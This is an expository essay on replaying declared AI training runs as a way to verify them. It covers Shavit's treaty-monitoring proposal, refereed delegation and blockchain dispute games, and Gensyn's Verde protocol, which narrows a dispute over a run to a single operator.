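# Verification Protocols from Decentralized Machine Learning as Precedents for Replaying Declared Training Runs

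## Two settings in which a training run is checked by running it again

Replay checks a computation by running all or part of a declared program again and comparing the result with the one the original operator reported. The method suits AI training because a finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that contains no readable record of how it was trained, such as which texts were used or how long a data center worked on it. Anyone who wants to know has to trust the party that trained the model or find a way to test what that party declares.

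Engineers of decentralized machine-learning networks need such a test for commercial reasons. Their networks connect clients, who want to have a model trained or get answers from an existing one (inference), with providers who rent out suitable processors over the internet. The client does not know the provider, cannot visit the machines and may never deal with the same provider again. A provider who earns a fixed fee per job is tempted to save electricity by running fewer steps than the client ordered, substituting a smaller model or returning invented numbers. Designers of these networks have responded with protocols in which other participants re-run the work. One such protocol, Gensyn's Verde, narrows a dispute over a training run to a single mathematical operation.

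A treaty on AI would raise a similar difficulty at higher stakes. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model beyond a certain amount of computation, or on data about dangerous pathogens. Each declares its training runs, and neither believes the other. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out how a government might check such declarations by re-running parts of the declared runs, and later proposals often return to that paper. No government appears to have agreed to replay. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint of June 2026, describe enforcement today as resting on what developers report about themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, relies on developers to count their own floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that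 make up training) against a threshold of about 10²⁵. A United States executive order of 2023 did the same with a threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025.

Both settings have the same roles. A prover has done a computation, a verifier wants evidence about it, and if they disagree, a referee settles the dispute, usually with far less computing power than either. In a network, the provider is the prover, and the verifier may be the client or another provider. Under a treaty, the prover is a state or its companies.

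A cheating provider does less work than it declares, while a cheating state has probably done more work or different work. The state may have trained past the limit or on forbidden data, then declared a smaller or more innocuous run. A protocol that catches skipped work may not detect this undeclared training.

### What a training run consists of

A declared run might train a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, for 100,000 steps. Each step feeds a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), computes how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts all the weights slightly. Both passes are long chains of operators, each of which is one mathematical operation on blocks of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication. A single step on a model this size runs well over a thousand operators.

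Every 1,000 steps the prover saves a checkpoint, which holds what the program needs to resume from that point. Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights, keeps two running averages for every weight, and Shavit notes that this optimizer state belongs in the checkpoint along with the weights. A checkpoint therefore holds three numbers per parameter, which at 32 bits (four bytes) each comes to about 96 GB. The checkpoints divide the run into 100 segments, and a prover who keeps one for every segment stores about 9.6 TB.

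Checkpoints make partial replay possible. A verifier who has the checkpoint at the start of a segment, the settings and the segment's 1,000 batches of data can re-run that segment without re-running the other 99, using one percent of the original run's computation.

A prover will not want to publish 96 GB files of weights, and a verifier will not want the prover to swap them for others after an inspection is announced. Publishing a hash of each file helps with both problems. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A checkpoint's published hash therefore serves as a commitment. The contents stay private, but the prover cannot later pass off another file as the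 original.

A Merkle tree does this for many items at once. The prover hashes each of the 100 checkpoints, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the prover to all 100 checkpoints. To show later that a particular checkpoint was among them, the prover supplies the neighboring hash at each step up to the root, which here means seven hashes, or 224 bytes. A tree can also be built over the 24 billion numbers within a checkpoint. That tree has 35 levels, so the proof for any one number takes little more than a kilobyte, and two parties can dispute that number without sending the whole file.

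### Shavit's proposal

Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a state would let inspectors in and hide things from them. Under this assumption, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence against the state.

In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each snapshot holds only a fragment of the weights. The firmware hashes the fragment and either stores the hash where nothing else can overwrite it or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The prover keeps the fragment. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load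 harmless weights just before each snapshot. Snapshots can still be rare, and Shavit's calculations assume one per chip every ten days.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They compare serial numbers, read out the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. How many chips they need to see depends on how large a run they hope to catch. Shavit works through a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the prover finishes that run in 30 days it ties up some 1,270 chips, and about 95 percent of them will have logged at least one snapshot by the end. A chip picked at random then has a probability *q* of roughly 1 in 8,300 of carrying evidence. To find at least one such chip with 90 percent probability, the verifier has to sample *s* chips so that

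1 − (1 − *q*)^*s* ≥ 0.9,

which works out at about 19,000 chips every 30 days. Shavit gives the annual figure as 232,000, or about 232 inspectors if each of them handles 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. For small runs the numbers get out of hand quickly. Catching one the size of GPT-3 among 10 million H100s would take more than two million inspections a year.

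Inspectors can learn very little from one chip's hash until they can connect it to a training history. The prover therefore has to keep a transcript of every training run, containing its settings (including the random seed), its data in order, and its checkpoints. For each snapshot an inspector finds, the prover must supply the transcript of the run that produced it.

Shavit gives four reasons why simply re-running the entire transcript fails as a way to test it. The prover does not want to reveal its data and weights. The replay would take as much compute as the original run. Tiny hardware-level differences make even honest repetitions diverge. And the prover might be able to construct a second transcript that ends in the same weights.

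The proposal borrows a shortcut from Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to establish who trained a model and hence who owns it. The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier checkpoint in each pair on the declared batches, and compares the result with the later one. If *W* is the declared set of weights and *W′* the recomputed one, the segment passes when the distance ‖*W* − *W′*‖ is below a small tolerance ε. In the running example, checking five segments would require five percent of the original computation. To protect secrets, the prover at first hands over only hashes of the transcript, then opens the files later inside a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks.

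None of this helps if the prover owns chips that nobody knows about, so the last part of the plan is a directory of AI chips and their owners. An international consortium would maintain it, tracking each chip from the factory onward. Shavit thought this feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometers or below.

Shavit acknowledges that the design is incomplete. Attackers have defeated versions of Proof-of-Learning with faked transcripts, and a treaty needs a stronger protocol because a state knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the fake than it spent on the training. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. AI chips also run climate models and other compute-intensive scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Some chips would have to stay exempt for now,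 and the guarantee would then cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

### What later governance papers kept

Replay remained in later papers, but confidence in the chip's own reporting declined somewhat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten methods and place audits of training transcripts among the inspections that a state could allow at its AI developers. They also list automatic reporting by chips, but warn that methods that depend on special hardware may need more research and have no record of working in practice.

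Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include replay in what they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier confirms entries, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and then checks whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A small number of unverified hours therefore does no great harm. The re-runs still require a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

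*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treatment and divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must establish that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. Replay helps only with the first task. For the second, Baker and colleagues propose other means, such as meters that record how much power the chips draw, or a chain of custody that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard.

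Baker and colleagues keep Shavit's on-chip logging as an option, but they doubt that current chips could withstand a state with unlimited physical access to them, and fixing the problem could mean replacing millions of chips. They therefore also use replay in a separate scheme that does not rely on reports from the prover's own chips. In that scheme, meters estimate how much computing took place, and re-runs on separate, secured chips test whether the declared work was real. They also extend replay to work other than training, such as re-running inference on a random sample of prompts or a physics simulation between two saved states. Because re-running alone may miss faked transcripts, they add tests for those.

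In 2025, the plan still included sampled re-runs, trusted clusters and chip tracking. The snapshots that had tied a transcript to a particular chip had become one of several possible sources of evidence.

### Why not use a cryptographic proof?

Cryptographers can already prove that a computation was done correctly, and a verifier can check the proof without repeating the work or seeing the model or the data. Researchers still consider replay because producing such proofs for large training runs takes far too much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimated overhead of about 5 × 10⁵, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues. If that figure is a multiple, a proof takes about half a million times as much computation as the training itself.

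The fastest system for proving training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step on a model of 13 billion parameters. That step is lighter than a step of full training, because LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Existing proof systems also work in exact integer arithmetic, so they prove a converted version of the program, whereas the processors in a real run round their results at nearly every operation. This difference matters for a treaty because the question is what those processors actually did.

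The same preprint proposes a way around both problems. It estimates that the system would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training and that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, but nobody has built the system. The paper lists thirteen open problems and says that failure on one of them, proving the backward pass at a useful scale, would force a redesign.

The proposal still includes a replay. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer loads the stored weights, runs the step again on its own processors and proves that sampled values match hashes from the original run. This works only if the second run reproduces the first bit for bit. Proofs that required less computation would spare the verifier from handling the prover's secrets, but the training computation would still have to be repeatable.

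### The argument from precedent

Among the governance papers, Shavit does not cite the network protocols, although they address a version of the same problem. His reference list includes nothing on dispute games, in which a referee narrows a long computation to one contested step, or on the older theory behind them. He does cite two papers on decentralized training, but as a warning that large runs might one day move to consumer chips outside the monitoring system. Scher and Thiergart likewise discuss distributed training as a way for a state to evade the rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite no network dispute protocol, and Baker and colleagues base their account of partial re-execution on Proof-of-Learning and its successors.

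The argument from precedent therefore has to be reconstructed. In its simplest form it says that networks already have methods by which strangers can settle, through replay, whether a provider trained a model as declared. Rival states distrust each other too, so they could use the same methods. For that inference to hold, five assumptions that the network protocols make would have to be true between states as well:

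1. Any disagreement about a run can be narrowed to a step small enough for a referee to check.
2. Honest re-runs of the same computation give the same result.
3. An honest verifier can see the inputs, and both sides accept the referee.
4. Being caught costs the prover more than cheating gains.
5. The computation that the verifier checks is the one that matters.

Three of Shavit's four objections to a full re-run correspond to items already in this list. Honest repetitions can drift apart, so their results may not agree. Secrecy can limit the verifier's access to the inputs. A second transcript can end in the same result as the first, so the verifier may have checked the wrong computation. Sampling and dispute games most directly address the fourth objection, the amount of computation a full re-run requires.

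Some assumptions carry over from decentralized networks to treaties better than others. Whether two processors round a sum the same way depends on hardware and software, and a treaty changes this only because the two sides may own different chips. Access to the inputs depends much more on who the parties are. A network client typically chose the program, supplied the data, and expects to receive the trained model, so the 9.6 TB of checkpoints in the running example contain little that must be kept from the client. Under a treaty, the verifier works for a rival, and the same files may be among the most valuable things the prover owns.

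## Refereed delegation and the search for the first disputed step

Cryptographers worked out how a weak referee can settle a dispute about a long computation before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a protocol for a client who cannot run a program and does not trust any of the servers that could. The client gives the same program and input to several servers. If at least one of them is honest, meaning that it runs the program as instructed and reports the result, the protocol guarantees the client the correct answer. The number of messages grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation, and the security depends on an ordinary hash function. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

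The client need not know which server is honest, and the other servers may all conspire, as van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain in *VerSum* (2014), which describes a later system of the same kind. Under a treaty, the prover and the verifier would act as the servers, and the referee would act as the client, choosing between their answers.

The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. If they all report the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) points out that if *k* dishonest providers report different false results, the referee will expose *k* − 1 of them and accept the false output of the last.

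Majority voting needs more honest parties than refereed delegation, which needs only one. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), a design for running AI models under the supervision of a blockchain, compares the two rules for ten parties who are each dishonest with probability one half. At least one party is honest with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, whereas a majority is honest only about 38 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the ten parties are independent, which allies or subsidiaries of one company are not. Majority voting cannot settle a dispute between two rival states, because their votes would always tie.

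Optimistic verification requires only one party to run the computation, while refereed delegation always requires at least two full runs. The single party's result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the usual form on blockchains, in which an operator posts a result and the data behind it without proof, anyone may dispute it during the window, and a successful challenge reverses the result and typically costs the operator its deposit. This avoids a second run when nobody is suspicious, but it fails if nobody is checking. Once a disagreement exists, both methods can use the same dispute game.

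### Why the search ends at a single step

Let *S*₀ be the state in which a program starts and *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ the states after each of its *n* steps. In a training run, a state is what a checkpoint would hold at that moment. The prover reports one such history and the verifier another, written *S*′₀ to *S*′ₙ. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both start from the same place, so *S*₀ = *S*′₀.
2. They disagree about the end, so *S*ₙ ≠ *S*′ₙ.
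3. Somewhere between the two there is a first position *k* at which the histories differ. It cannot be position 0, so the parties still agree on *S*ₖ₋₁.
4. At step *k*, then, both began with the same state and reported different results. The program permits only one result, so at least one party has this step wrong, and a referee who runs step *k* alone will see which.

An honest party cannot lose this test, because each of its states follows from the previous one by the program's rules. If neither party is honest, both may have accepted a false *S*ₖ₋₁, and the referee learns only who continued correctly from there.

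The parties find such a step by binary search, or bisection. They compare hashes of their states at the midpoint, then search the second half if the hashes match and the first half if they differ. They repeat this until a single step remains. If a dishonest party reports states that differ from the honest ones, then match them, then differ again, the search may find a later divergence instead of the first. The referee can still use that result, because it needs only one step where the parties agree on the state before and disagree on the state after.

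In the running example of 100,000 training steps, suppose the two histories agree up to step 70,000 and differ from the next step onward. The parties compare step 50,000 and agree, then step 75,000 and disagree, then step 62,500 and agree, which leaves 12,500 steps to search. The search takes at most 17 rounds, because 100,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). If each party sends one 32-byte hash per round, they send at most 1,088 bytes in total.

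The prover in that example kept a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. Seven rounds on the stored checkpoints identify the disputed segment, and both parties then re-run it to produce hashes for the last ten rounds. A treaty verifier who replays only a sampled segment would skip the first seven rounds. The verifier starts from the prover's declared checkpoint, so the two sides automatically agree on the starting state, but the verdict covers only that segment.

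The proof requires the program to be deterministic. If two honest parties' processors round a sum differently, the search will still lead to a single step, and the referee will convict whichever party's hardware rounds differently from its own. The parties must also agree on the program, the data and the order of the batches before they start, or their histories may differ at position 0.

Commitments have to be binding throughout the game. Otherwise, a party could revise its answer about step 62,500 after seeing the other's hash and keep moving the dispute to a different step. Finally, both parties have to answer every query, because a search that needs seventeen replies from each side cannot continue if one is missing.

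### Truebit and the blockchain as referee

A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together without a central authority. Ethereum, one of the best known, can also run programs, called smart contracts. Every computer that maintains the record repeats each contract's work, so participants can trust the result, but contracts can do only limited computation. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Agatha* that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 integer matrices would far exceed what Ethereum then allowed in one block of transactions. The combination of trusted results and limited computation makes Ethereum a natural referee for a dispute game.

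*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed Truebit, a system that uses Ethereum as the referee. A Solver does a task off the blockchain and posts the result. A Challenger who disagrees starts a dispute, and Ethereum's miners, the operators who maintained the chain at the time, act as Judges. In each round, the Solver divides the disputed stretch of the computation into *c* equal parts and posts a Merkle root of the machine's full state at the end of each. The Challenger names the first root that differs from its own, and the next round covers the part that ends at that root. A computation of *t* steps takes log *t* / log *c* rounds. At the end, the Solver opens only the few memory cells that the disputed step touches, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the posted states, and the Judges carry out that step to settle the dispute.

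A larger *c* means fewer rounds but more data. With *c* = 100, the search through 100,000 training steps takes three rounds instead of seventeen, and the Solver posts 9,600 bytes of hashes.

Teutsch and Reitwießner illustrate the game with matrix multiplication, which neural networks perform constantly. The Solver claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The Challenger picks one entry of *C* that it thinks is wrong and posts the running totals of the sum that should produce it. The Judges check only that the totals begin at zero and end at a number different from the Solver's entry. The Solver must then find one total that does not follow from the one before it, and the Judges check that step with one multiplication and one addition. If the numbers are rounded, the running totals depend on the order of the additions, so both sides would first have to agree on that order.

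Truebit drops the assumption that an honest party exists. Its designers thought it unrealistic to expect anyone on a large public network to check other people's work without pay, so the protocol pays checkers and plants deliberate errors to keep them alert. It also sets a time limit on every move, and a party that exceeds the limit loses immediately.

### Rollups and the problem of delay

Dispute games are used mainly in rollups, services that process transactions outside Ethereum and then post the transaction data and the updated account state to it. The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). A party that makes a claim about the new state locks up a deposit, and the major rollups allow challenges for roughly seven days so that an honest party has time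 to get its moves recorded. The amount secured shows that people will rely on a dispute game when money is at stake, but it is weaker evidence of how the games perform in a hard-fought dispute. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected their own game to be played rarely, since a wrong answer and a false alarm both carry high penalties.

Even a party that always wins can suffer from the games if it has to play too many of them. Conway and colleagues calculate the worst case for a protocol that settles disputes one after another. With *m* − 1 dishonest challengers, a correct result may have to wait for

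*T*ₑ + (*m* − 1) × *T*_d,

where *T*ₑ is the time to run the program and *T*_d the longest time one dispute can take. Twenty challengers who are prepared to lose could hold up a correct result for twenty weeks if each game takes one.

Offchain Labs, the developer of Arbitrum, designed BoLD to replace its original protocol, largely to stop such delay attacks. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, report that the new protocol resists these attacks with lower deposits and without significantly increasing Ethereum's work. Each side commits to a whole history of states, not only the final one. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the search narrows from a block of transactions to a large step within the block and then to a single instruction. All honest parties who run the same program arrive at the same history, so one correct history can compete against every false one at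 once, and the time to a verdict is limited regardless of the number of challengers. Arbitrum launched BoLD on its main network on 12 February 2025.

Other protocols arrange disputes as tournaments. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) first matches conflicting claims against each other until one remains. Challengers then dispute that claim in rounds that can include more and more simultaneous games. Winners reuse the deposits they collect, so an honest party needs only a constant amount of money to start. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of challengers, so doubling the challengers adds a roughly constant number of rounds.

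Delay through repeated challenges would be easier to contain under a treaty than on a blockchain, where an anonymous attacker can file challenges under hundreds of invented identities. A treaty would have a short list of parties, and states could not add to it by inventing identities. A hostile verifier could still challenge one declared run after another, forcing its rival to use computing time on re-runs, so the treaty might need a quota on challenges.

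### From processor instructions to neural networks

Truebit and the rollups rely on virtual machines, simplified processors simulated in software, because a referee can repeat any one of their instructions exactly. This approach is poorly suited to training on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A GPU performs thousands of operations in parallel, so there is no single agreed list of instructions to search. These virtual machines also forbid floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic used in nearly all training. Updating the Merkle root is harder too. A processor instruction changes only a few bytes, which requires a handful of new hashes, but a training step changes nearly all of the 24 billion numbers in the example's checkpoint, so committing to the new state means hashing about 96 GB again.

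Speed may be the greatest obstacle. Zheng and colleagues reported that three image-recognition networks ran on average 620 times slower in a restricted virtual machine than they did directly. If the example's training run took 30 days, each party would need about 51 years to produce its history at that rate. Teutsch and Reitwießner had already noted that few people would join a verification game that lasted longer than a human lifetime. The 620-fold slowdown comes from answering queries rather than training, and Zheng and colleagues expected GPUs to widen the gap.

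Agatha, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, avoids the virtual machine. It describes a network as a graph of operators, which each party computes at full speed on its own hardware. In a dispute, the parties first find the operator on which they differ, then break it into individual additions and multiplications and find the disputed one. A smart contract on Ethereum emulates that operation. Agatha slowed the networks by 3.0 percent on average. An undisputed result cost about as much in Ethereum fees as three simple transfers, and a full dispute cost about as much as 86. To make honest results match, Agatha fixes the order of sums and requires every machine to follow the same rounding standard. Zheng and colleagues tested only inference and left training for later.

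Conway and colleagues' opML keeps a virtual machine but uses it as little as possible. The machine imitates a simple older type of processor, MIPS, and stores its memory in a Merkle tree of 27 levels with 32 bytes at each leaf. That amounts to 4 GB, far too little for the 26 GB version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Conway and colleagues wanted to run. They therefore divide the game into two phases:

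- In the first phase, the parties search the network's graph of operators, which they can compute on ordinary processors or GPUs.
- In the second phase, they translate only the disputed operator into virtual-machine instructions and search those, loading each piece of data into the 4 GB memory when an instruction needs it.

In a network of 1,000 operators with a million instructions each, a single-phase game would need a history of a billion instructions. The two-phase game needs a history of the 1,000 operators and a history of the million instructions in the disputed operator. This is faster because the other 999 operators can run at normal speed. Both games take thirty rounds, which the two-phase game splits into ten to find the operator and twenty to find the instruction.

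The reported tests are modest. *OPML*, a post by the developers on an Ethereum research forum, reports that a small network for recognizing handwritten digits ran in the virtual machine within two seconds, and that an entire challenge finished within two minutes on a local test copy of Ethereum. The developers also ran LLaMA on an ordinary PC without a GPU, but neither the post nor the paper gives timings for a dispute over it. The speed-up they give for the second phase, tens to hundreds of times, is an estimate from the design. To keep results identical, opML converts models to fixed-point numbers, which can slightly reduce accuracy, and performs floating-point arithmetic in software that works the same way on every machine.

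Conway and colleagues argue that the same method covers training. The parties would first find the disputed training step, then the operator, then the instruction. They report no experiment on a training run. Verde later developed this approach for large language models, but its search ends at the operator.

### Deadlines and silence between states

Networks rule against a provider that doesn't respond in time because a smart contract cannot distinguish a refusal from a power cut. Without a time limit, a cheating provider would stop answering to avoid losing the dispute. The rule also means that an honest provider whose machines fail when a response is due loses its deposit, though the network continues to operate.

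If a treaty copied the rule, a government that failed to send a message in time would be found to have violated its commitments. It could reply that its data center was offline, or that its security service had to review the material first, and sometimes this would be true. The other parties would have to decide whether to believe it, which is the kind of judgment the game was supposed to make unnecessary. A treaty referee may also have nothing to seize, whereas a smart contract holds the loser's deposit before the game starts.

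The prover has a weaker case for withholding data on grounds of secrecy during the search than at its end. During the search, it sends only hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights, so a short deadline is reasonable as long as it leaves time to re-run a segment. To settle the final step, the referee needs the actual inputs. Teutsch and Reitwießner count it as an advantage of their game that only the disputed part of a computation becomes public. But if the search stops at a whole training step, that part includes the model's full weights, and a government would have good reason to object to revealing them.

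A state that wanted to stall would do better to withhold the run's inputs before the game begins, because it cannot miss a move in a game that has not started. The verifier needs the program, the data and a starting checkpoint to compute its own history. Rollup operators publish their transaction data with each claim, and Agatha and opML both assume that every verifier can get the inputs. The treaty could close this gap by counting a run as declared only once its inputs are somewhere the verifier can use them, such as the trusted cluster in Shavit's proposal.

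If both sides have a week for every reply and answer simultaneously, a seventeen-round search can last almost four months. Posting 100 hashes per round, as Truebit's method permits, reduces that to three weeks. Instead of setting a deadline for each reply, the treaty could give each side a total allowance for the whole dispute, like a chess clock, so that a state could lose two days to a real outage and still finish on time.

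A long dispute also benefits a dishonest state more than a dishonest rollup operator. A rollup delays the contested payment until the dispute is over, so the operator gains little by dragging it out. A state can go on training or using its model during the dispute, so it has a reason to answer every message on the last permitted day. The treaty would have to specify whether work on the model stops during a dispute and what a failure to respond proves. Treating a missed deadline as a failed replay that triggers an inspection may be enough against Shavit's covert adversary, but a government that no longer cares about appearing to comply can abandon the process at any point.

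Other, seemingly minor rules could also decide a dispute. The parties need to name the exact version of the program and the hash function, and agree on the smallest step that the referee will run. They need more than one channel to the referee, with receipts for their messages, because Agatha and opML both assume that every party's messages will always get through. They also need to agree on the order in which a checkpoint's numbers enter the hash, because two honest parties who save identical weights in different orders will publish different hashes, which the protocol will treat as a disagreement.

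## A dispute over a training run, narrowed to one operator

In February 2025 Gensyn, a company building a network for machine-learning work, published Verde, which extends the search through a graph of operators from inference to training. The referee settles a disagreement about an entire training run by executing a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication.

In Arun and colleagues' protocol, the client first fixes everything that affects the result: the starting weights, data, optimizer, batch size and model. The client describes the model as a graph of operators in a standard format such as ONNX. The graph lists each operator after those whose results it needs, so all parties work through the operators in the same order. At least two providers then run the job, and a dispute begins only if their results differ. If they return more than two different results, the referee can compare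 them two at a time or hold a knockout tournament.

A dispute between two providers has two phases. Phase 1 finds the first training step they disagree on, and Phase 2 finds the first operator they disagree on within that step.

### Phase 1: finding the training step

The simplest method would be for both providers to hash their weights and optimizer state after every step, but this is slow for large models. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed less than a second to hash the state of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 2.5 seconds, and one with 8 billion took about 15 seconds. At 15 seconds per hash, hashing the state after each of the 100,000 steps in the running example would take more than 17 days, while hashing only the 100 checkpoints would take 25 minutes.

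Providers therefore log only a few checkpoints during training and fill in the gaps if a dispute arises. Suppose one provider invents the result of step 70,437 to save electricity, and the other does the work:

1. Both providers send the 100 hashes that they logged during training, one for every 1,000 steps. The hashes match at step 70,000 and differ at step 71,000.
2. Each provider loads its own checkpoint for step 70,000 and re-runs the next 1,000 steps, this time logging a hash every ten steps. The hashes match at step 70,430 and differ at step 70,440.
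3. Each provider re-runs those ten steps and logs a hash after every one. The hashes match at step 70,436 and differ at step 70,437.

Each provider has now sent 210 hashes, or less than 7 kilobytes, and re-run 1,010 steps, about 1 percent of the run. If the original run took 30 days, the re-runs take a little over seven hours.

The last re-run starts from step 70,430, a state that neither provider saved during training. The providers can save all 100 temporary checkpoints during the first re-run, which takes up another 9.6 TB until the dispute is over. They can instead keep only the hashes and repeat the 430 steps from step 70,000, which adds less than half a percent of the run.

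Binary search would take seventeen rounds to find the same step. Arun and colleagues chose not to use it because they expect providers to compare fewer than 100 hashes at a time, and sending them all at once is more efficient than exchanging one per round.

In general, a provider that logs *N* checkpoints at every level first re-runs one *N*-th of the run, then one *N*-th of that, and so on. The total share of the run that it repeats is

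1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1).

The series stops when a single step is left, so 1/(*N* − 1) is an upper limit. A larger *N* means less repeated work in a dispute, but it also means more storage for every run, including runs that nobody disputes. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 32 bits each, the trade-off looks like this:

| Checkpoints logged (*N*) | Share of the run repeated in a dispute | Storage for weights only | Storage for weights and optimizer state |
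|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 32 TB | 96 TB |

Arun and colleagues put storage at a few hundred gigabytes for *N* = 20 and a few terabytes for *N* = 100, but they leave out the optimizer state, so the last column is more realistic.

### Phase 2: finding the operator

Once the referee knows the disputed step, it could load the state after step 70,436 and run step 70,437 itself. It would have to receive 96 GB of data and would need even more memory to hold the step's intermediate results. Arun and colleagues estimate that narrowing the dispute to one operator reduces the referee's communication and computation by two orders of magnitude.

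The client's graph describes only the forward pass. Standard software can add the operators of the backward pass and the optimizer's update automatically, so that one graph covers the whole training step. Both providers run the disputed step again and write a record for each node of this larger graph, where a node is one operator together with its connections. The record contains:

- the nodes that supply its inputs and the nodes that receive its outputs;
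- the operation and its settings;
- a hash of each tensor (block of numbers) that goes into the operator;
- a hash of each tensor that comes out.

Each provider hashes every record and sends the referee the hashes in order. For a step with 2,000 nodes, each list is 64 kilobytes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both providers for the full record there. Such a position must exist for the same reason that a first disputed step must.

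If the hash of a checkpoint covered only the weights file, a dishonest provider could publish the hash of false weights in Phase 1, then send a list of correct records in Phase 2. The two lists would match throughout, so the referee would have a disputed step but no disputed operator.

Verde prevents this by building the checkpoint's hash from the records. The hash that a provider sends in Phase 1 for step 70,437 is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of all the records from that step. In Phase 2 the referee rebuilds the tree from the list it receives and checks that the root matches, which it won't if the provider has changed even one record. The root also commits the provider to the new weights, because the operators that update the model output them.

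This format requires more hashing than the published timings cover. The 15 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model cover only its weights and optimizer state, but a root over the records also requires a hash of every intermediate result in the step. Arun and colleagues report no time for hashing those results. A provider also has to write the records while the step is running or rerun the step later, because it cannot compute the root from a saved checkpoint file.

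A treaty would have to specify the format of a state's commitments before training starts. If the state commits only to hashes of whole checkpoint files, the referee has no short way to connect those files to individual operators.

### How the referee decides

The two records can differ in the graph's structure, an input or an output. The referee needs to run part of the model only when the disagreement is about an output.

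If the records differ in structure, at least one provider ran a different model from the one the client ordered, perhaps by leaving out a layer or using an operator that needs less compute. The referee can compare the records with the client's graph to see which one matches.

If the records show different hashes for an input, the referee has to find out where that input came from. If it is a weight from the starting state, which both providers accepted in Phase 1, the referee asks each provider for a Merkle proof that its version belongs to that state. Only the honest provider can supply one. Merkle proofs also settle disagreements about the training data, so this step would expose a provider that used other batches.

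If the input instead came from an earlier operator in the same step, the providers already agree on that operator's record, because the disputed record is the first one that differs. The referee requests the earlier record and reads its output hash. A provider whose disputed record gives a different hash for the same tensor is wrong.

When the records differ only in an output, both providers claim to have performed the same operation on the same inputs. The referee cannot settle this by comparing hashes, which show whether two tensors are identical but not whether either is the correct result of a multiplication. It therefore gets the input tensors from the providers, which it can check against the agreed hashes, and runs the operator. In the running example, the provider that invented the result of step 70,437 would lose at this stage if it had described the graph and the inputs correctly.

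Running even one operator can be demanding for a referee using a laptop. According to Arun and colleagues, the largest operator in most language models is the matrix multiplication that compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. The parties can split it into many multiplications of a matrix by a single column of numbers, each of which needs only dozens of megabytes of memory. For example, a matrix with 128 numbers for each of 100,000 tokens takes 51 MB at 32 bits per number. The parties can also keep dividing the operator in further rounds, as Agatha does, until the referee has to check only one addition or multiplication.

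All of these rules assume that two honest providers get identical bits, which Gensyn tries to ensure with a library called RepOps.

### What has been tested

Arun and colleagues estimate that refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much compute as an ordinary run, counting both full runs and the slowdown from RepOps. They estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation.

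Their experiments support only part of this estimate. They implemented the dispute protocol in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, but they report how much RepOps slows down models and not how long a complete dispute takes. The small share of repeated work and the reduction in the referee's work follow from the protocol's design, and the arithmetic is simple enough to trust. It doesn't include the time the parties need to write and hash thousands of records, or how often the software fails during a dispute.

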